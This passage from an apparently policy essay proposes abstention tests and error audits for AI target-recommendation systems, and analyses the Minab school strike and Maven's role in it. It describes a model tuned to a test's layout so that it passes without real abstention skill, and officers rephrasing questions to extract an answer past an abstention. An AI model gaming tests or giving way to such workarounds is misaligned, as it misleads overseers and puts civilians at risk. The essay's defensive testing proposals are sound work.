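A system can reach a respectable abstention rate by declining cases it would have got right while guessing on hard ones. Testers can check for this by making it answer the 800 cases on which it abstained. If 10% of those forced answers are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the voluntary ones, the system is abstaining on cases it is more likely to get wrong. If the two rates are about the same, its abstentions reduce coverage without lowering its error rate. Analysts should also rate each case's difficulty before the test, so that a large number of easy cases, such as obvious tank parks, can't pull down the average error rate.

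If every undated entry in the test has a blank field labelled "last verified", a developer can train the model to abstain whenever that field is blank. The model may then fail to abstain when an undated claim appears in the middle of a paragraph. Testers should keep the cases private and write a fresh batch for each test, with the same gaps in a different layout. A system that does much better on the old layout than on the new one has been tuned to the old layout.

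An abstention can be lost between the model and the commander. A model may report that the evidence on a warehouse is insufficient, a second program may shorten this to "possible rocket store", and the commander's slide may then read "rocket store". If each of three hand-offs loses 10% of the abstentions it receives, about 73% reach the commander. The system should pass on each abstention as a separate label that no summarising program can edit. To check this, testers can insert 100 abstentions at the start of the process and count how many appear on the approving officer's screen.

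An officer may be able to get around an abstention by rephrasing the question. Suppose a model correctly abstains 95% of the time, and an officer asks about the same building in ten different ways. If the attempts are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one produces an answer. The system should therefore keep abstaining on that building, however the question is worded, until somebody adds new evidence to the folder. The software should also show the approving officer every earlier reply. Testers can check this protection by telling officers to try to get an answer, then measuring how often the system still abstains after ten attempts.

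An officer who sees no objection from the model may mistake its abstention for clearance. The screen should display "not assessed", and the software should block the nomination until a named officer records what other evidence supports it. Testers can add abstentions to the planted-error exercise for reviewers and count how many nominations officers approve without looking further. Under the law on doubt, a house that nobody can identify counts as civilian, so an abstention should never make an attack easier to approve.

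### Military objections

The most serious objection is delay. If a model abstains on a suspected rocket launcher, the launcher may fire while analysts look for more evidence. But the officer may still attack after an abstention, based on a drone feed or a report from troops nearby. A force can also set a looser error limit for launchers than for houses. Some people will still die because a model abstained. A minister who sets a strict limit accepts this, and should ask testers to report coverage for urgent cases separately.

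Workload is easier to estimate. If a system examines 1,000 buildings a day and abstains on 40% of them, analysts have 400 to assess. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 133 hours, or 17 analysts on eight-hour shifts. At 5,000 buildings a day, it takes more than 80 analysts. The model still saves work, because without it analysts would have to assess every building, but it saves less than its supplier may have promised. A commander who doesn't have 80 analysts can leave some buildings alone or examine fewer. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, says that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise. Abstention sends the difficult cases back to those people.

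An enemy could also provoke abstentions on purpose. If contradictory reports make the model abstain, the enemy can spread rumours that every rocket store contains a clinic. This would probably work to some extent, and the better a model is at noticing contradictions, the more exposed it is. Ignoring contradictions is worse, though, because an abstention only delays the attacking force, while a confident wrong answer can get civilians killed. In the tests by Li and colleagues, models given conflicting reports tended to pick one version and ignore the other, so an enemy could determine which one the model used. The force should test the system against people who try to make it abstain, and treat a sudden fall in coverage in one district as a possible sign of deception.

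Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, thinks AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight". But in the same article he warns against constraining AI needlessly, and expects that restrictions will be hard to loosen in time as the technology improves. That difficulty is a good argument against banning particular methods. It is a weaker argument against limiting results, such as with a maximum error rate, because a better model can answer more cases under the same limit without a rule change.

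### Rules that already ask for something similar

The nearest American rule on stopping and asking a person is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which applies to weapons. A weapon system that can't complete an attack within its limits of time, place and other constraints must end the attack or get more input from its operator. Weak evidence about the target doesn't trigger this requirement. Scharre (2023), in a commentary for CNAS, points out that the 2023 version also softened the wording. The directive used to say that testing and training would "ensure" this behaviour, and now says they will "provide sufficient confidence" in it.

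American intelligence analysts have had to report uncertainty for much longer. According to the National Intelligence University, a 2004 law requires checks on whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, implements the law through a directive, *ICD 203*. It directs analysts to explain how likely a judgement is and how confident they are in its basis. It also lists factors for describing sources, including the age of the information and whether it is still current.

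An analyst who reports rockets in a warehouse should therefore already say how old the picture is. The same standard should apply if a model drafts the report and the analyst signs it. It is less clear whether the standard applies to a chat answer that never becomes a formal product.

The directive's history also shows why a requirement needs definitions. The National Intelligence University found that agencies used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive did not define them. *ICs Struggle to Express*, an article on the CIA's website, describes an early use of numbers. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment that put percentages on judgements in two of its main product lines.

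The defence act for fiscal year 2026 goes further on testing. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports that it requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its efficacy and safety. The act also calls for testing standards and benchmarks where agencies use widely available models such as ChatGPT. Those standards could include unanswerable cases, but the article doesn't mention any requirement that they do.

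Three proposals in Congress would come closer.

| Proposal, as drafted in May or June 2026 | Does it cover advice on targets? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* | Yes, if the software is part of a weapon system | Prompt feedback to operators on the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs" |
| Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* | Yes, explicitly | Procedures for passing uncertainty up for human review, and a record of known limitations |
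| A House subcommittee's text for the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* | Yes, including target development | An updated policy on testing, audits and periodic review |

Schiff's wording is the most useful for abstention, because a system that reports whether its data are sufficient must be able to report that they aren't. The bill's scope is a weakness, because it counts systems that cue targets to operators as semi-autonomous weapons but might not count a chatbot that summarises reports. Gillibrand's bill would cover such a chatbot, because it applies to "intelligence fusion or target recommendation" in support of lethal decisions. It would also require a senior official to approve each application in writing. None of the three texts sets a minimum abstention rate or a maximum error rate.

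Civil aviation already has a similar requirement. Satellite-navigation receivers approved for instrument flight must warn the pilot when they can't confirm that the aircraft's position is reliable. Regulators accept that the receiver will sometimes be unavailable, because a wrong position can be more dangerous than none.

### What a reviewer could require today

A military can impose an abstention requirement without a new law. Legal reviewers can make it a condition of approval, and a buyer can write it into a contract as a performance standard. Testers could enforce some parts of the requirement sooner than others.

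A force could already demand these ordinary software features: separate replies for abstention and refusal, a date and source for every factual statement, a label that remains when the text is summarised, and a block on nominations that nobody has assessed. Coverage is also easy to measure, since testers only have to count answers.

The unanswerable cases are nearly as practical. A small team could write four hundred of them and their twins in several months at most, because the analysts only have to judge what the evidence in a folder can support. Part 3 would be the best place to start because it tests for a known danger, and a model's failures on it would be useful to know even if the force did nothing else.

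The 1% error limit is much harder to enforce because testers need independent evidence of what 2,000 sites really were. Until a force has that evidence, it could test with fewer cases and report the looser limit those cases support.

Separate limits for every group are not yet practical if the groups are narrow. Four kinds of target in three kinds of place make 12 groups, and each needs at least 150 error-free answers to meet the 2% limit. The test would need at least 1,800 answers, or 3,000 cases at 60% coverage, even if the system made no mistakes and the cases were evenly spread. A reviewer could begin with two or three broad groups, such as cities and open country, and approve the system only for groups with enough answers.

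Current models might fail all of these tests, and none has a published result on cases like these. If every model fails, a force could still use one to collect and date the reports on a warehouse, and leave the judgement about the warehouse to its analysts.

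## Watching for errors in use, and the Minab school strike

Testing will not catch every wrong nomination, so a force also needs a way to notice them once the strikes begin. The best-documented recent example is the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Journalists have reconstructed much of how the school became a target, but mostly from unnamed sources, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

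### The strike and the dead

Associated Press (2026) reported that the Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a walled compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. JURIST's *UN decries missile attack on Iran elementary school in emergency debate* (2026) reports that a missile hit the school at about 10:45 a.m. and that most of the girls there were between 7 and 12 years old. A United Nations fact-finding mission later concluded that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

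Counts of the dead differ. The UN mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and O'Connor gives a similar total of 156. In March the mission's chair had put the toll at more than 168 people, according to UN News (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, a toll repeated by Egypt Independent. A press release from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026), puts the total at roughly 175, including around 120 children. The number 168 appears both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed, so somebody may have confused the two.

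The United States and Israel both initially denied responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, but later expressed doubt about who was responsible and agreed to go by the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The US military has still not formally accepted this. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

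### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building used to be part of the base next door. The New York Times concluded from satellite images that a fence was built between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026). Officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which manages the military's main target database, according to the New York Times article reprinted in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

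An analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. But the analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the record.

The Decoder also reports that the imagery behind the target was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, and was recent enough to show the fence. The database label was an older mistake that people kept accepting.

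The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. These details suggest that other records probably contain the same kind of error as the one at Minab. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about the flaws, a spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

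Vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies, might have caught the mistake, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, and a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the vetting of first-day targets would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined so much as a career during two decades of counterterrorism that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the jobs.

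Cooper testified to Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* (2026). This could be true without contradicting the other accounts. An active missile site next door would be a lawful target, but the school would not be one unless Iran was using the building itself for military purposes.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to meet the law of war's requirement to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission saw reasonable grounds to treat the strike as the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. That is a graver charge, because an army can break the rule on precautions without anyone committing a crime.

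### AI's part in the strike

Public accounts of AI's role conflicted in March. The Washington Post (2026) found that the school had been on an American target list, but Central Command declined to say whether AI had played any part. Sources told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Others blamed Claude, and Defense One (2026) replied that those critics misunderstood the chatbot, which is only one part of the larger Maven Smart System.

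Bloomberg published the most detailed account in September, drawing on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. The sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

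Some readers read too much into this. Erfan (2026) puts all the blame on AI in the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the article lists flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts alongside over-reliance on AI.

Bloomberg's and Semafor's accounts are compatible. People made the original error when they failed to update the record. Maven then repeated it in what looked like a fresh recommendation, which gave officers who trusted the system another reason not to check again. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. That was his opinion, but the Pentagon also says that Maven doesn't select targets on its own.

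No public source establishes whether a language model handled the school's file or whether other software in Maven produced the recommendation. Nobody has said what the officers saw on their screens, including whether the age of the imagery was visible. It is also unclear whether they would have attacked the site without the recommendation, since it was on a target list anyway. The strike is therefore evidence about the whole targeting process, and it would be a mistake to count it simply as a language model's error.

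### Whether other safeguards would have caught it

A test of the model's accuracy would probably have missed the error. If testers had scored Maven's nominations against the official database, they would have marked the school as a correct nomination. Testers with independent evidence might have found that, say, 2% of the old barracks in the database had become something else. That would have justified rechecking all of them, but the rate wouldn't have shown which ones were wrong. If the school had been the only wrong target among the first day's 1,000, the error rate would have been 0.1%, well below a 1% limit.

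A human reviewer with new evidence could have caught the error. Semafor reports that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the site, and that satellite imagery revealed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the outdated file, and did not compare current images with older ones, had little reason to doubt it. Adding a second or third officer with the same file would have helped very little. Looking up each site and comparing images might take twenty minutes, or about 42 eight-hour shifts for 1,000 targets. That is feasible for fixed buildings that planners have had on their lists for years.

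Abstaining when data is stale looks like the easiest safeguard to add, and it doesn't require a language model. Ordinary software could block the nomination of any building unless its folder contains an image from, say, the past 90 days and the name of someone who compared that image with the record. The rule has to check the date of the evidence. Staff had reviewed the Minab building several times, so a rule that checked the date of the last review might have let it through. The rule also has to require that a person examined the new image, since a program could attach one automatically and satisfy the date check.

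Nobody outside the military knows how many of the first day's targets would have failed a 90-day rule. If hundreds would have failed, commanders would have had to refresh them or not strike them. That would be a serious burden in an emergency, but an attacker that chooses when a war begins can refresh its first targets beforehand.

A language model with access to the 2019 note might also have caught the error. In benvanroo's view, comparing a note in one system with a label in another is the sort of work such models do best. But nothing connected the note to the target database, and a better model would not have changed that.

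### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

The Pentagon used to have more people whose job was to look for this kind of mistake. After a series of strikes killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 directing the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration set up teams to do so. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), the teams worked with commanders on target planning, checked that targets were military sites and helped draw up no-strike lists. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by 90%.

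A former Pentagon worker told TribLive that work to update the no-strike lists stopped after the cuts. A Central Command spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person assigned to the mission, but gave no other details. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike, and linked this to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

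A full team might not have saved the school. The same former worker said everyone in the office knew the no-strike list was already out of date, and the building had carried the wrong label for about a decade, including the years when the teams were at full strength. But the specialists were a check that did not rely on Maven, and the Pentagon cut their number just as nominations were increasing. If one of ten people remains and the software produces five times as many nominations, that person has fifty times as many to assess as each of the ten had before.

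### Central Command's changes

Since the strike, Central Command has used more AI to check its intelligence. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes to Maven by the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The command has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

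The refreshed reviews address the Minab error most directly, although it is unclear from the public account whether an officer can skip them. The anomaly flags could help too. Suppose a database holds 10,000 sites, and 100 of them have become schools, clinics or homes since anyone last updated their records. A program flags 90% of the changed sites and mistakenly flags 5% of the unchanged ones, producing 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms. Checking all 585 at twenty minutes each would take 195 hours, which is manageable for a large command.

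The other ten changed sites get no flag. Officers may trust those ten more than before because the software checked them and didn't flag them. Staff who already placed too much confidence in Maven seem likely to make this error of omission. Central Command has not published how often the software misses a changed site or flags an unchanged one.

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps. This is a sensible way to choose which sites to check more closely. An enemy could abuse it by labelling every rocket store a clinic, but if analysts only use the labels to decide which sites to review, the force would lose some time but no lawful targets.

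Maven still can't correct the official databases by itself. This is probably wise, because a model that could rewrite a record could also introduce errors into it. But when an analyst confirms a flag, somebody has to enter the correction by hand. The 2019 note got lost at that step, and The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could lead to another deadly mistake.

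### A monitoring procedure

An armed force that wants to know its error rate during a war needs a routine for measuring it. The routine below is a proposal, and no armed force is known to have published a similar one.

1. Log every output, with the model version, the prompt, the sources and their dates, the reviewer's decision and the time the reviewer spent.
2. Audit a random sample of strikes. Staff from outside the targeting team establish what each site was, using evidence that the system did not have.
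3. Investigate every credible report of civilian harm, whoever makes it.
4. Retest the system after any change to the model, the prompts or the databases.
5. Stop using the system when the audits reach a signal fixed in advance.

Logs would settle much of the argument about Minab by showing whether Maven recommended the school before or after officers put it on a list, how old the evidence on the screen was, and how long anyone looked at that evidence.

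Random audits and investigations of reported harm serve different purposes, and a force should keep their results separate. Suppose it carries out 13,000 strikes, receives reports of harm from 200 of them, and finds that 60 of those 200 hit the wrong target. Investigators can find out what caused the 60 errors. But as with the records that Khan obtained, the share of reported strikes that hit the wrong target (30%) is not the error rate for all strikes. Dividing 60 by 13,000 doesn't give that rate either, because some wrong strikes go unreported. The force can estimate it only from a random sample of all its strikes.

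To learn how often the software alone is wrong, the force also has to audit a random sample of nominations, including those that officers rejected.

Retesting is the step most likely to lapse during a war, because the people who make each change see it as an improvement. Each of the dozens of changes to Maven, for example, may have made the system safer, but a new feature that flags inconsistencies could also alter which targets the system recommends. No test results from before and after the changes are public.

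### When to stop

Suppose a force will accept wrong targets in 1% of its strikes and audits 100 strikes chosen at random. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of finding four or more errors is

1 − Σ (from j = 0 to 3) C(100, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.018, or about 2%.

Four errors in 100 audits would therefore be rare for a system that meets the limit, so it is more reasonable to conclude that the system doesn't meet it. The force can adopt the rule "stop at the fourth error in 100 audits". It doesn't have to finish the batch, because the remaining audits can't change the outcome.

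The same formula shows how often the rule would catch a system that is worse than it should be.

| True error rate | Chance of four or more errors in 100 audits |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 3% | 35% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 99% |

The rule usually catches a system with a disastrous error rate, but a system with twice the permitted rate would pass six times out of seven. A larger audit does better. If the force audited 1,000 strikes and stopped using the system at the 18th error, it would catch a 2% error rate about 70% of the time and would stop a system with a 1% rate less than 2% of the time.

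Repeating the audit raises the chance of a false alarm. If the force audits a new batch of 100 every month, a system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 20% chance of triggering the rule at least once in a year. With weekly batches, the chance is 62%. The force could raise the limit to five errors, but it would then catch fewer bad systems. It may prefer to accept some unnecessary pauses and investigations, because people die when a bad system is missed.

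Speed is a bigger difficulty. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If an audit takes ten days, the force will hit another 3,400 targets before it learns the result, and at a 5% error rate about 170 of those will be wrong. The audits therefore have to begin with quick, provisional answers from satellite images and public information, which seems feasible. A US official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school, and within a week investigators had signs that outdated intelligence was partly to blame.

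A rule that counts errors would also not have been triggered by Minab, since a system with a 1% error rate should produce one error in 100 audits. A force needs a second trigger for severe errors. After a mistaken strike on a school or hospital, it could suspend every nomination that rests on the same kind of evidence until it finds the cause. In Iran, that would have meant suspending nominations of all buildings without a recent image. It is not publicly known whether Central Command did anything similar during the remaining weeks of the air campaign. In September, Bloomberg described the command's changes, but it's unclear when they took effect.

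Suspending use of the evidence behind the targets is more useful here than suspending the software. If the command had switched Maven off on 1 March and gone back to working by hand, its analysts would have picked targets from the same database.

Someone other than the commander who needs the targets has to set the signal beforehand. During a campaign, that commander can always find a reason not to count an error. The Israeli officers' account of Lavender's falling cut-off score suggests that people who are short of targets will loosen a limit they control.

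### Errors that nobody investigates

This arithmetic assumes that auditors recognise every wrong strike they review. Suppose that 5% of strikes hit the wrong target, but auditors properly investigate only one strike in five and record the rest as correct. They will measure an error rate of 1%. The chance that 100 audits trigger the stop rule drops from 74% to 2%, and the system appears to meet its limit exactly.

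The remedy is to count unresolved cases separately. If an audit of 100 strikes finds 58 correct, two wrong and 40 unresolved, the error rate is between 2% and 42%. Reporting it as 2% assumes that all 40 unresolved strikes were correct. Leaving them out gives 2 in 60, or 3.3%, which assumes that they have the same error rate as the others. Their error rate may well be higher, because a strike is harder to investigate when it has destroyed the building and killed the witnesses.

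Armed forces tend to find fewer victims than outsiders do. In early 2024 Central Command struck targets in Iraq that it had identified with Maven's help. According to Airwars, up to three civilians reportedly died, and the Pentagon admitted to one. The numbers are small, but the gap is consistent with the larger ones Khan found in Iraq and Syria.

The Minab inquiry shows how long a single case can take. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Cooper telling Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end". In June, senators filed a defence bill that would block much of Hegseth's travel money until Congress received the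 report, according to Associated Press (2026). The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) then sent a letter demanding an unclassified version by 20 July. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's October story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. There is no sign that the Pentagon has published it since.

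The Minab strike killed more than 100 children and drew the attention of 25 senators, the UN and most of the world's press. Other strikes get far less scrutiny. Amnesty International USA (2026) cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed in the air campaign, and Minab accounts for about 7% of them. Many of the others may have died in attacks on lawful targets, so their deaths can't all be counted as targeting errors, and finding out which ones were would require an investigation.

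While the Pentagon published nothing, Airwars spent months going through public material and documented the names and ages of the dead, as it describes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). Outside investigators can often establish who died and what the building was, but they can't tell whether the cause was a model, an old map or a tired officer, because they can't see the target folder.

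An audit rule could also remove the incentive to delay inquiries. If a strike counts as correct until the force finishes its own inquiry, officials who want a low error rate have a reason never to finish it. Under a stricter rule, the audit would fail if more than ten of the 100 cases remained unresolved after 60 days. A strike would also count as an error once strong outside evidence indicated that it was one, until the force published evidence to the contrary. Under that rule, the Minab school strike would have counted as an error within weeks.
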